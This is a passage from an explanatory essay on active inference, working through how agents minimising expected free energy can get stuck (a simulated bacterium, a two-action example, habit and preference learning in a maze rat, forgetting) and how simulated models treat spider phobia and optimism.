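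These averages include instrumental agents that had learned to climb the gradient, so they do not isolate the stuck ones. But a bacterium that always tumbles needs only to predict tumbles. Ranking the agents by their errors in ordinary operation would put the purely instrumental ones first, although more than a third of them never learned the task.

### How the bacterium comes to run

Tschantz and colleagues next gave a failed model to an agent that minimised expected free energy, and they tracked how the agent scored each action. At first, running and tumbling offered the same information gain, but tumbling had the higher instrumental value, so the bacterium tumbled. Each tumble made it more certain about the effects of tumbling and left it less to learn from tumbling again. The score for running stayed the same because the bacterium learned nothing about running.

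After about 900 steps, running scored better than tumbling, so the bacterium ran. The instrumental value it assigned to running had not risen during those steps. Running scored better only because the bacterium had less left to learn from tumbling. Once it ran, it discovered that running kept it facing up the gradient, the instrumental value of running rose sharply, and it kept running.

Two of the researchers' settings affect this result. They used a learning rate of 0.001, so each observation added only a thousandth of a count, and 900 tumbles added less than one full count. The figure of 900 is therefore a poor guide to how long an escape would take elsewhere. They also multiplied instrumental value by one tenth to keep it in the same range as information gain. This made information count for ten times as much, relative to the goal, as it does in the plain formula for expected free energy.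 They correctly note that changing the prior preferences could have had the same effect, but this means that the escape depends on a choice of scale as well as on the theory.

### When information gain is too small

An example with invented numbers shows what can happen without that adjustment. An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. It knows that the first succeeds with probability 0.6, so it has nothing left to learn about that action. It has never tried the second. Its starting counts for the second action are one success and three failures, so it expects a success rate of 0.25, but the true rate is 0.9. The agent plans one step ahead and always takes the action with the lower expected free energy, G.

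Suppose its prior preferences give success a probability of 0.9 and failure 0.1. The known action then has the higher instrumental value, by

(0.6 − 0.25) × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 0.35 × 2.197 ≈ 0.77 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The information gain from one trial is the agent's present uncertainty about the outcome, 0.562 nats, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if it knew the action's true success rate, 0.458 nats. This comes to about 0.10 nats. The agent would lose 0.77 nats of instrumental value by trying the action, which is more than the information it would gain, so it doesn't try. Its beliefs therefore stay the same, and it makes the same choice the next day.

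Reducing the agent's confidence in its estimate would not be enough to make it try the action. If it still expected a success rate of 0.25, it would expect to learn more from a trial, but never more than 0.56 nats, because a single outcome can't remove more uncertainty than the agent has about that outcome. An agent would reach this limit if it thought the action either always works (with 25 per cent probability) or never works (75 per cent). It would learn which was true from one attempt, but it still would not try.

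Weaker preferences do make a difference, as the table shows.

| Preference for success and failure | Instrumental gap | Information gain | G of known action | G of untried action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.984 | 1.649 | Known action, permanently |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.678 | 0.644 | Untried action |

The agent tries the new action if its preference for success is below about 0.57. Four successes in a row then raise its estimate of the new action's success rate from 0.25 to 0.625, above the known action's rate. But if the first two attempts both failed, which has a one in a hundred chance of happening, the agent would expect to gain only 0.07 nats from a third attempt and lose 0.09, so it would return to the known action permanently.

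The agent with the stronger preference for success therefore never finds the better way to achieve it. Multiplying instrumental value by one tenth, as in the bacterium study, would reduce the gap from 0.77 to 0.077, and the agent would try the action at once.

### Planning further ahead

In this example, the agent makes no random choices. If it instead chose at random, with probabilities set by G as in the café example, it would try the new action about 34 per cent of the time even with the strong preferences, and would soon learn how good that action was.

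The example also assumes that the agent plans only one step ahead. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes longer planning as adding up expected free energy over successive actions. Longer planning does not help if the agent compares only fixed sequences. A plan to try the new action once and then use the known one nine times scores 0.67 nats worse than using the known action ten times, the same difference as for a single step. A trial is useful because the agent can change what it does next if the trial goes well, which a fixed sequence does not allow.

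Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, distinguish a fixed sequence of actions from a rule that selects each action based on the current state. In their simulations, rules did better than fixed sequences when the results of actions were partly random. They also describe earlier methods such as sophisticated inference, in which an agent searches a tree of possible futures and accounts for how its beliefs would change along the way.

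An agent that plans in this way can take the value of a trial into account. With counts of one and three, it gives the new action a 6.4 per cent chance of being better than the known one. Knowing the true rate would bring it 0.0064 extra successes for each later choice, averaged over all the rates it considers possible. The first trial lowers its expected successes by 0.35. If its only goal were successes, it would therefore try the action if it had enough later choices ahead. It would need at least 55 to make up this loss, and more in practice, because one trial does not reveal the rate.

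Planning ahead still helps little when the agent is very confident in its mistaken belief. With counts of ten and thirty, the expected success rate is again 0.25, but the agent now gives the new action only about a three-in-a-million chance of being better. It would not consider a trial worthwhile over any planning horizon of ordinary length, however wrong its belief was.

### How much curiosity is enough

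Another remedy is to give information more weight. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study agents that choose the action with the highest value of

β × information gain − expected regret

They prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth if the curiosity coefficient, β, is always large enough. β must be at least the smallest ratio of expected regret to information gain among the available actions, where regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best one. The agent must also start with finite uncertainty, and the true hypothesis must lead to outcomes that the agent can tell apart from those of its rivals. Under similar assumptions, they also derive a limit on total regret.

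In the two-action example, the plain formula for expected free energy corresponds to a β of 1. If each failure counts as a regret of 2.197 nats, the agent would make its first trial once β exceeded about 7.4, while the theorem's condition requires a β of about 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but may be conservative. The weighting in the bacterium study is equivalent to a β of 10.

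They checked the theorem in a small simulated world with coefficients of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.05, averaging over five runs. Reliable learning required enough curiosity. But when they applied the method to locating the source of a chemical plume, a very large β made the estimates worse because the agent explored too widely. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) therefore proposes a coefficient that rises when useful information is scarce relative to regret and falls as the agent approaches the knowledge it needs.

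The guarantee depends on a model that includes the truth, and Li and colleagues warn that it can weaken when the model is wrong or the world changes. Curiosity may also lead the agent to favour evidence that fits its existing beliefs.

### Do exploration bonuses do the same?

A reinforcement learning agent can settle too early on a poor action. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying things the agent is uncertain about. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) claim that active inference makes such ad hoc additions unnecessary, because expected free energy already combines exploration with the pursuit of goals. But they also argue that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the theory's assumptions could in principle be rewritten as active inference. If so, an agent with a suitable bonus is already an active-inference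 agent, which makes the claimed advantage hard to test.

In the two-action example, several standard methods do better than expected free energy with one-step planning. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it thinks best but sometimes chooses at random. Thompson sampling draws a possible success rate for each action from the agent's beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. A Bayesian upper-confidence-bound agent rates each action by an optimistic estimate of its success rate. In a simple version, the true rate has a 1/t chance of exceeding the estimate in round t. The table shows when each agent would first try the better action.

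| Method | First trial of the untried action |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy, preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | Never |
| The same, with instrumental value multiplied by one tenth | Round 1 |
| ε-greedy, choosing at random in one round out of ten | After 20 rounds on average |
| Thompson sampling | After about 16 rounds on average |
| Bayesian upper confidence bound | Round 16 |

The upper-confidence-bound agent eventually tries the untried action because its estimate of that action becomes more optimistic over time. The one-step agent's information gain from the untried action stays at 0.10 nats in every round. The bacterium's information gain from running did not grow either, but its gain from tumbling shrank until running had the better score. In the two-action example, the known action provides no information gain to begin with, so the scores never change.

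A larger comparison supports the concern. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) tested an approximate active-inference algorithm on problems with 10 to 80 actions, where agents had to find the one action that succeeded slightly more often than the rest. All the algorithms learned in the same way and differed only in how they chose actions. Unlike the best existing methods, active inference was inefficient in the long run when the best action stayed the same. But it did substantially better than versions of Thompson sampling and the Bayesian upper confidence bound when the best action changed from time to time.

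As the two-action example suggests, the poor long-run result may arise because an agent that stops exploring too soon keeps losing in every later round. In a changing world, old knowledge goes out of date, so there is always something new to learn. *Active Inference with People* (2026) reports simulations with 5, 10 and 30 options in which active inference roughly matched Thompson sampling in one set-up and beat it in another, given suitable priors. The advantage of active inference seems to depend on the task and on settings that someone has to choose.

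Tschantz and colleagues accept that random exploration could help an agent out of a bad bootstrap, but doubt that it would work in complex environments. In the bacterium's small world, random agents learned models as accurate as those of agents that sought information. In a larger world, the information seekers' models were considerably more accurate. Expected free energy has the further advantage of directing exploration towards matters that affect the agent's goals, and the agent stops exploring once it knows enough to act well. This explains why the bacteria guided by expected free energy needed the fewest learning steps.

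But Tschantz and colleagues expect a similar trade-off in any reinforcement learning that uses a model of the world, and say other ways of balancing exploration with goals could bring the same benefits. The objection is therefore largely right about how to escape a bad bootstrap, because an agent does so by trying the neglected action, whatever leads it to try. Replaying old experiences, a common technique in reinforcement learning, would not be enough on its own, because the stuck bacterium has no experience of running to replay.

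### Where expected free energy comes from

Proponents of active inference could still argue that their exploration term is better justified, because it follows from the free energy principle. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* takes the standard view that agents expect a priori to follow paths that minimise expected free energy. The usual argument is that an agent that reduces free energy now must also expect to choose plans that will reduce it later.

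Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, two of whom also worked on the bacterium study, question the last step. They ask what the free energy of a future moment would be and construct what they consider the natural answer. They take the ordinary formula, apply it to a later time and average over the observations the agent predicts. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, keeps the main property of ordinary free energy, because it is an upper bound on expected surprise. It is related to expected free energy by

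G = free energy of the future − information gain

An agent that minimised the free energy of the future would pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible, much as ordinary free energy penalises an agent for moving its beliefs further than the evidence requires. If the agent's beliefs are exact, adding the information gain back to G leaves only the negative of the expected log preference, the score that the purely instrumental bacteria used. Extending free energy into the future in the most direct way therefore produces the agents that got stuck 36 per cent of the time.

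Millidge and colleagues conclude that information gain is part of expected free energy "by construction". They do not object to using expected free energy, but they see no reason why the free energy principle should require this particular formula. Their alternative, based on the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, contains the same information gain. They also suspect that a fully optimal account of exploration would have to link successive time steps and include learning, both of which an agent needs to foresee the later benefit of a trial.

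Nuijten and colleagues' more recent answer keeps ordinary free energy as the only quantity to minimise and adds "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These priors make the agent expect to choose plans that leave many states possible, to enter states that produce clear observations, and to receive observations that change its beliefs about the model's parameters. Minimising ordinary free energy then amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to several sets of parameters that the agent learns as it acts. These include the parameters that govern how actions change the state, which the bacterium also had to learn.

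This answers the complaint that planning and perception need different formulas. But Nuijten and colleagues choose the epistemic priors to produce expected free energy, and a critic can ask why an agent should have those priors, just as Millidge and colleagues asked why it should subtract information gain. The derivation also gives information no more weight than it already had in G, so the agent with strong preferences has no new reason to try the better action.

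## Habits and preferences learned from one's own behaviour

The bacterium got stuck because it was mistaken about what running does, but an agent can also get stuck just by learning from its own past behaviour. If it counts how often it has carried out a policy, repetition alone can make that policy more likely. If it counts how often it has been in each place and treats the counts as preferences, it comes to prefer the places where it has been most often. In both cases the agent's behaviour produces the counts, which then influence what it does next.

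### A rat that learns where the food is

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat starts in the centre. Either the left or the right arm contains food, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat can make only two moves per trial and cannot leave the left or right arm once it has entered. The correct arm provides food 98 per cent of the time. Under the rat's prior preferences, food is about twenty times as probable as a neutral outcome, which is in turn about twenty times as probable as an arm without food. Each difference is 3 nats.

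The rat already knows the layout of the maze and the effect of each move. It has to learn which side the food is usually on, so it counts the trials with food on each side, starting both counts at eight. While it is unsure, its best plan is to visit the cue and then collect the food. Once it is fairly confident, its best plan is to go straight to the food and spend both steps there.

In one simulation the food stayed on the left for 32 trials. The rat checked the cue for about the first 16, then began going straight to the left arm. A short calculation explains the timing. If the rat's confidence that the food is on the left is p, going straight there is worth 6 × (2p − 1) nats, because the rat will spend two steps either with food or without it. Checking the cue first is worth about 3 nats, for one neutral step followed by one with food. The two plans are equally good when p is 0.75, if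 we ignore the 2 per cent of failures and a small difference in information gain. After 16 trials the rat's counts are 24 and 8, so its confidence is exactly 0.75.

The researchers then moved the food to the right arm. The rat went to the left arm four more times before it returned to checking the cue, and it eventually learned to go straight to the right. When the food was moved, the rat's counts were 40 and 8, which gave a confidence of 83 per cent, and each failure added one to the smaller count. The same rough calculation predicts five or six wrong trials, compared with the four observed, and about one more for every three extra trials with the food on the left before the switch.

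Friston and colleagues had switched habits off in this simulation, so these errors were not habits, although they look like them. The rat kept visiting the empty arm because of what it believed about the food, and each visit gave it evidence against that belief. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* reports a similar pattern. In the first few trials, its simulated rats considered both arms before choosing, then stopped doing so until the rewards changed. A routine that depends on confidence can correct itself in this way as long as following it exposes the agent to evidence of the mistake.

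### When a plan becomes a habit

In further simulations the rat could form habits. It had eleven policies, ten of which were fixed sequences of two moves, such as going to the cue and then left. The eleventh was the habit, a rule linking each state to the next regardless of the rat's current goals. The rat learned this rule by counting its own transitions from one state to another while it followed its plans. It also counted how often it used each policy.

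The habit eventually took over from a plan that prescribed the same moves, because the habit accounted better for what the rat observed. Under the plan, a rat at the cue could have come from the centre or been at the cue all along. The habit's transition counts made it almost certain that the rat had come from the centre. The rat therefore inferred that it was acting out of habit, which added to the habit's count and made the same inference more likely in the next trial.

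When the food stayed on one side for 64 trials, the rat's habit of checking the cue and then collecting the food grew until it became routine. By then the rat could have gone straight to the food, as it had when habits were switched off. But the habit had formed while the rat still thought both sides equally likely and checking the cue made sense, and the rat kept doing it. It chose faster than before, but had one less step with the food in every trial.

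Psychologists test whether an animal's behaviour is habitual by making the reward worthless. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a common version, in which experimenters pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. If the rat keeps doing what used to earn the food, they classify the behaviour as a habit. Friston and colleagues devalued the food for their simulated rat by changing its prior preferences so that it preferred the neutral outcome. When they did this at trial 16, the rat changed its behaviour at once, before it had encountered the devalued food, and then formed a habit that suited its new preferences. When they waited until trial 48, the rat kept collecting food it no longer wanted, and each repetition strengthened the habit.

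The two simulations show that the rat's behaviour stopped responding to its preferences somewhere between trials 16 and 48, but not how abruptly. They also show that steady behaviour is poor evidence of a steady preference. Anyone who watched the second rat without knowing about the change would conclude that it still liked the food. Friston and colleagues cite a theorem that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs, and they concede that active inference probably makes no new predictions about behaviour as such. An experimenter has to intervene, as in the devaluation test, to tell a habit from a preference.

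Habits can also serve an agent well in a changing world. When the food switched sides at random from trial to trial, the rat took about 16 trials to form a habit of checking the cue. This habit kept leading it to the food because the cue showed where the food was. It would not have helped if the rat's preferences had changed, since the cue gave no information about those.

### How repetition outweighs a better plan

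Before the rat has observed anything in a trial, it gives each policy π the probability

P(π) ∝ exp(ln E(π) − γG(π))

G is the policy's expected free energy, and γ is the precision, or confidence, with which the agent applies G. E(π) is the policy's count divided by the total for all policies. As the trial goes on, the rat also considers how well each policy explains its observations so far.

*Active Inference: A Process Theory* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) uses the same maze but omits the term ln E. The rat has only the ten planned sequences, and their probabilities depend on G before the first observation. It learns which side the food is on, so repetition can make its behaviour more regular, but only by changing its beliefs about the food. In the 2016 version, repetition also directly makes a policy more probable, even if the rat has learned nothing about the results.

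Suppose an agent has two policies with one count each and uses one of them twenty times. The counts are then 21 and 1, which gives the familiar policy an advantage of ln 21, or 3.04 nats. If γ is 1, the other policy becomes more probable only if its expected free energy is lower by more than 3.04 nats. The advantage would be 3.60 nats if the agent averaged the logarithm over its remaining uncertainty about the probabilities, as the 2017 paper does for other counts.

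A disadvantage of three nats is hard for a plan to overcome. An agent whose prior preferences give success a probability of 0.9 and failure 0.1 values certain success over certain failure by only ln 9, or 2.20 nats. After nine uses of the familiar policy, the counts are 10 and 1, which gives that policy an advantage of 2.30 nats. If neither policy offers any information, the agent then favours the familiar one even when it knows that this policy will fail and the other will succeed.

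If the agent always takes the most probable policy, it will keep failing, and each failure will add to the habit's count. If it samples policies according to their probabilities, it will still choose the better one about 30 per cent of the time even after twenty uses of the habit. Each of those choices adds to the better policy's count, so the agent would soon recover. Raising γ to 2 would also allow recovery, because the better policy's advantage from its results would then be 4.39 nats, which exceeds the habit's advantage of 3.04.

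Saini, Ponzo and colleagues (2022), in *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, use habit counts to model depersonalization disorder, in which people feel detached from their own bodies. Their simulated agent senses an alarming heart rate although its surroundings look safe, and it believes that nothing it does will change this. It can still dissociate, which in the model means treating its body's signals as too noisy to use. Each episode adds to the count for dissociating. Over the first fifty episodes, the heart rate needed to trigger an episode fell and the episodes became longer, which is also how the disorder typically progresses in patients.

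The researchers supplied both the conflicting signals and the belief that there was no escape, so the simulation does not explain how a person comes to be in that position. They also scaled the heart rates afterwards to look realistic. The model adds a way for a response to become habitual without any success to reward it, because having dissociated before makes the agent dissociate more readily.

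### Learning what to want

A habit changes what an agent does but can leave its preferences unchanged. For an agent to learn preferences from its behaviour, as it learns habits, it must act before it has any preferences. In one simulation with the maze, Friston and colleagues made every outcome equally preferable, and information gain alone still produced a regular pattern of behaviour. The rat went to the cue in every trial because doing so reduced its uncertainty. It then stayed there or returned to the centre, avoiding the left and right arms because their results were slightly unpredictable.

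In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) let agents learn preferences from their own behaviour. The agents counted the outcomes they encountered and used the counts as prior preferences. In a game where a player crosses a frozen lake to reach a Frisbee without falling through a hole, the agents could become "hole-seeking or Frisbee-seeking", because nothing in the learning rule marks a hole as bad.

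Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended the method to larger worlds. Their agent first learns a model of its surroundings from random movements, and the researchers then freeze the model. After that, the agent chooses its actions by expected free energy and updates its preferences as it goes from one episode to the next. For each state i, the rule is

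new count = old count + α × (how strongly the agent believes it was in state i)

where α is a learning rate. The preference for a state is its count divided by the total. Every count starts at one, so at first the agent prefers nothing in particular. When it scores a plan, it draws a set of preferences at random from those that its counts make plausible. With few counts, therefore, what it wants can vary considerably from one decision to the next, and with many it hardly varies.

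In another version, the agent learns preferences over reward signals instead of states. It treats these signals like any other observation, so it has no built-in preference for higher rewards. It may come to prefer a low reward simply because it has seen it often.

The researchers tested the method on a frozen lake of 16 by 16 tiles. They removed the game's usual points for reaching the goal and penalty for falling into a hole, and added a second, lesser goal. They ran 50 episodes of preference learning with ten random seeds. When the map stayed the same, the agents that learned preferences over states ended up moving within a small part of the lake, and their counts for that area kept rising. In other runs, the researchers rearranged the tiles at regular intervals and started each episode from a new place. The agents in these runs remained uncertain about what they preferred and continued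 to explore.

Sajid and colleagues also built a three-dimensional room with coloured tiles on the floor, which the agent saw only as images of 32 by 32 pixels. They again compared a constant world with one that switched between the original floor and a random one. In both environments, the agents formed confident preferences when the world stayed constant and kept exploring when it changed. Since the agents' model of the world stayed frozen, these differences in behaviour came from the learned preferences.

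An invented example shows why constancy has this effect. An agent lives in a house with four rooms and starts with a count of one for each. It happens to spend its first ten steps in the kitchen, so the counts become 11, 1, 1 and 1. This gives the kitchen a preference of 0.79 and each of the other rooms 0.07, a gap of 2.40 nats. Unless another room offers enough information to make up the difference, the agent stays in the kitchen and the gap grows. If something had moved it through the house, with ten steps in each room, every count would be 11 and it would have no favourite.

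Sajid and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as adaptive, and preferring familiar places is useful when those places are safe. But the agent's preference for the kitchen doesn't depend on how good the kitchen is for it, and Sajid and colleagues accept that an agent can acquire preferences at odds with its objective goals. They give kleptomania as an example.

The changes in these experiments also happened while the agents' preferences were still forming. An agent that had spent thousands of steps in a constant world would have far larger counts and respond much more slowly to the same changes.

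### Firm goals and prescribed routes

Learning in a constant world concentrates an agent's preferences on a few states. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, studied how such concentration affects what an agent finds out about the world. They set the preferences themselves and kept them fixed. The agent started in the top left corner of a 3-by-3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner, without knowing at first what its moves did. It could choose among 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which led to the goal.

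An agent with a hard goal gave almost all its preference to a single tile. One with a soft goal spread its preference over several tiles, giving more to those nearer the goal. The researchers tested each type with and without goal shaping, in which they specified a separate preference for each step to mark out a route. They ran ten agents of each combination for 200 episodes.

| Type of goal | Without goal shaping | With goal shaping |
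|---|---|---|
| Soft | At least 60 per cent of agents succeeded in most episodes; 15 per cent of time at the goal | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Hard | At least 60 per cent of agents succeeded in most episodes; 14.2 per cent of time at the goal | All agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |

The agents' time at the goal looks low because even a perfect agent could spend only one step in five there. Without goal shaping, the hardness of the goal made little difference. Success in both groups dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered.

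Torresan and colleagues attribute such failures to how expected free energy is calculated for unfamiliar plans. The agent favours plans with lower scores, and part of the score measures how far its predicted location at each future step differs from its preferred location. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gives the goal tile a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. Predicting with certainty that it will be on a wrong tile adds 4.61 nats to the score, while a prediction spread evenly over all nine tiles adds only 1.91. A familiar route that reaches the goal on the fourth move therefore scores 13.90 nats, because the agent predicts three steps on wrong tiles. An unfamiliar four-move plan with evenly spread predictions scores 7.62, so the agent favours it. If the agent instead has a preferred tile for each step along the familiar route, that route scores only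 0.33 and the agent favours it over the unfamiliar plan.

Agents without a prescribed route therefore tried plans they knew little about. They failed more often as a result, but they discovered all six routes to the goal and learned more about what their moves did. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if an obstacle blocked one of the routes, though they did not test this. If they are right, the agents with a perfect training record would be the worst prepared for a change, and their record would be a poor guide to how they would pursue the goal under other conditions.

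### Three senses in which a value is robust

A learned value may survive contrary experience because nothing updates it. The goals in the grid were fixed in this way, like the body's preference for a temperature of 37 °C. Even if an agent repeatedly fails to satisfy a fixed value, the value changes only if someone changes it from outside, as Friston and colleagues did when they made the rat stop preferring food.

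A value can also be slow to change because it is based on many counts, whether the preference itself is strong or weak. This resistance is finite. If two outcomes have counts of 100 and 1, it takes 99 experiences of the neglected outcome to make the counts equal. If the counts are 1,000 and 1, it takes 999.

Finally, a value can persist because it leads the agent to experiences that add to the value's counts. The agent in the kitchen goes on preferring the kitchen because it stays there, and the rat after trial 48 strengthened its habit each time it collected the unwanted food. In a group, other people's behaviour can supply some of the repetitions. Such a value may have very few counts. The agent with two policies got stuck at 10 to 1, and a single use of the other policy would have freed it, but it never chose that policy. The stability of such a value is therefore weak evidence of whether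 it would last if someone else chose the agent's experiences.

### How forgetting changes the balance

Forgetting has no effect on a fixed value. It makes a value with many counts easier to change, but it can make a value harder to change when the agent's own behaviour supplies the evidence for it. Suppose an agent loses 5 per cent of every count before adding a new one. If it keeps experiencing the same outcome, the count for that outcome never exceeds 20, because at that level each new experience only replaces what the agent forgets. If it then experiences only the alternative, the alternative's count becomes the larger one in 14 steps, whereas an agent that forgot nothing might need 99 or 999.

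This works only if the agent sometimes uses the alternative policy. An agent that always repeats its favourite policy adds nothing to the counts of the others, and forgetting keeps shrinking them. The table shows the advantage, in nats, of a policy the agent keeps using over one it never uses, when both start with a count of one. In the last column, the agent loses 5 per cent of only the part of each count above its starting value of one.

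| Uses of the policy | No forgetting | Counts fade towards zero | Counts fade towards one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.04 | 3.61 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 8.12 | 3.04 |
| 200 | 5.30 | 13.25 | 3.04 |

When counts fade towards zero, the agent forgets the alternative faster than the habit, and the habit's advantage grows without limit. The advantage never exceeds ln 21, or 3.04 nats, if counts fade towards one instead. Forgetting 20 per cent at each step would lower this limit to ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

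The difference affects whether the agent adopts a better plan when one becomes available. Suppose the plan's expected free energy is 4 nats lower than that of the habitual policy, γ is 1, and the agent always takes the most probable policy. Without forgetting, the agent would ignore the plan once it had used its habitual policy 54 times. With counts that fade towards zero, it would ignore the plan after 26 uses. With counts that fade towards one, it would adopt the plan however long it had practised the habit.

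The effect of an interruption also depends on how the agent forgets. Suppose the agent cannot use either policy for 60 steps but keeps forgetting. If all its counts shrink in proportion, their ratio stays the same and the habit returns at full strength. If the counts decay towards 1, an advantage of 3.04 nats falls to about 0.65, and even a slightly better plan could then displace the habit.

All of this holds whether the value is good or bad. The counts that kept the simulated rat checking the cue while the food moved about also kept it collecting food it no longer wanted. An agent that forgets fast enough to drop a harmful preference after 14 contrary experiences would drop a beneficial one just as quickly.

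## Fear, optimism and depression: expectations that decide what a person tries

A woman who is afraid of spiders and leaves the room whenever she sees one never learns what would happen if she stayed. Her fear lasts for the same reason as the simulated bacterium's mistaken belief about running. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a common psychological treatment, addresses such fears in two ways. In cognitive restructuring, a therapist helps her question the thought that spiders are dangerous. In exposure, she stays near a spider until her fear subsides or she learns that nothing terrible happens.

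Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek (2021), in *Simulating the computational mechanisms of cognitive and behavioral psychotherapeutic interventions*, modelled both treatments with active inference, using only simulated patients. Their example was spider phobia, but they suggest the same model could describe people who avoid parties, public places or close relationships.

### Why avoidance preserves the fear

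When the simulated agent sees a spider, it can approach and then interact with it, or run away and reach safety. Running away causes high arousal and negative feelings, and reaching safety also causes negative feelings because the agent has missed something it wanted to do. Smith and colleagues set the agent's preference at −12 for serious harm, such as a bite, −1 each for high arousal and negative feelings, and 0 for every other outcome.

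The model distinguishes two kinds of belief. The agent's explicit belief is the probability it gives to the spider being dangerous, which a real patient could report. Its implicit beliefs are learned expectations about what will happen if it approaches or runs away, and they depend on whether it thinks the spider is dangerous or safe. Another parameter sets how much believing the spider is safe improves the outcomes the agent expects. At 0.9, an agent that thinks the spider is safe expects an approach to go well. At 0.1, it expects harm even from a spider it believes is safe, much as some people know their fear is irrational and still run away.

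In a rough calculation from these settings, running away carries a total penalty of 3 units. Approaching a dangerous spider carries a penalty of 13, and approaching a safe one carries 1.3 if the parameter is 0.9. Ignoring information gain, the agent should approach only if it puts the chance of danger below about 15 per cent, so even an agent that is 80 per cent sure the spider is harmless will run. At even odds, the expected penalty for approaching is about 4.2 units higher than for running away. Information gain cannot make up that difference, because learning which of two possibilities is true is worth at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

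In the simulations, an agent with a strong belief in danger kept avoiding the spider over 100 trials. Its choices were partly random, but not random enough for it to learn that the spider was safe. Running away taught it nothing, because running away has the same outcomes whether or not the spider is dangerous. Smith and colleagues call this avoidance internally rational, since it is the best choice given what the agent believes. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* that some apparent biases in patients are close to correct reasoning, given the patients' concerns. A patient could therefore think carefully about her fear and still keep avoiding spiders, which is why Smith and colleagues stress the therapist's role in getting her to try something else.

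Protective behaviour can produce more of what a person fears. In *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness*, Broberg, Thacker and colleagues (2026) describe people who feel a rocking sensation and stiffen their posture to control it. The stiffness changes how they sway and makes the rocking more frequent. About a quarter of people with acute dizziness still have symptoms after three months, by which time doctors expect recovery, often despite evidence that the body has compensated for the original cause. Broberg and colleagues propose that the dizziness maintains itself once a patient infers that nothing she does can resolve it. They support this with theory and patients' accounts, not a treatment trial.

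### What exposure changes

Smith and colleagues simulated exposure by preventing the agent from running away for up to 200 trials, which represent time spent with the spider, not therapy sessions. To do this, they gave the approach policy an overwhelming prior probability, using the same term that represents habits. Afterwards the agent could choose freely again.

Exposure ended the avoidance in every condition, but the agents had learned different things. The table compares agents whose thoughts had a weak influence on their expectations (0.1) with those whose thoughts had a strong one (0.9).

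| Initial belief that the spider is safe | Influence of thoughts | Exposure needed | What the agent revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Weak | About 100 trials | What it expects from a dangerous spider |
| 10 per cent | Strong | About 100 trials | Whether this spider is dangerous |
| 50 per cent | Weak | Fewer than 50 trials | What it expects from any spider |
| 50 per cent | Strong | Less than from 10 per cent | Whether this spider is dangerous |
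| 90 per cent | Weak | Little | What it expects from a safe spider |
| 90 per cent | Strong | None | What it expects from a safe spider |

The differences arise from whether the agent attributes its experience to safe or dangerous spiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects a calm encounter 5 per cent of the time with a dangerous spider and 90 per cent of the time with a safe one. One calm encounter then raises its belief that the spider is safe from 10 to 67 per cent, and a second raises it to 97 per cent. From then on, the agent attributes nearly all its good experiences to safe spiders, and its expectations about dangerous ones hardly change. If it instead expects a calm encounter with a safe spider only 6 per cent of the time, the first one raises that belief to just 12 per cent. The agent then attributes most of the experience to dangerous spiders, and gradually learns to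 expect calm from those too.

Smith and colleagues predict that an agent that has only decided that one particular spider is safe will relapse when it meets another it believes is dangerous. They therefore suggest that, before exposure, therapists should aim for uncertainty ("it might hurt me, and it might not") instead of confidence in safety. They also suggest helping patients treat a frightening thought as just a thought, which weakens its influence on what they do.

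Smith and colleagues tested neither of these predictions in patients. They inferred the relapses from the expectations that remained after exposure. But they cite experiments on conditioned fear that fit the model. Fear returns less often when the link between a signal and an unpleasant event weakens gradually than when it ends abruptly. A gradual change suggests that the old situation has become safer, while an abrupt one suggests a new situation, so the fear stays attached to the old one.

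The treatment that best prevents relapse in the model also has a drawback. An agent that has learned to stay calm around spiders it considers dangerous will also stay calm around spiders that really are dangerous. Smith and colleagues accept that patients have to learn when avoidance is appropriate, and they restrict their advice to unwarranted fears.

### Three simulations of optimism

Expecting a good outcome can also determine what a person tries. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) simulated agents that can be in an optimistic or a pessimistic state. An agent's level of optimism is the probability it assigns to being in the optimistic state.

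To study how optimism might disappear during childhood, Fisher and colleagues exposed 200 agents to random sequences of positive and negative events over five simulated years. The agents could not act. They all started with an optimism of 0.8, because the researchers think humans and other animals are born optimistic. Agents that experienced more negative events ended up less optimistic. One agent, for which 98 per cent of events were negative, finished with an optimism of 0.07 and had learned to associate high arousal with pessimism, a pattern the researchers compare to anxiety. Another, for which 56 per cent of events were positive, finished at 0.86 and had not learned that association.

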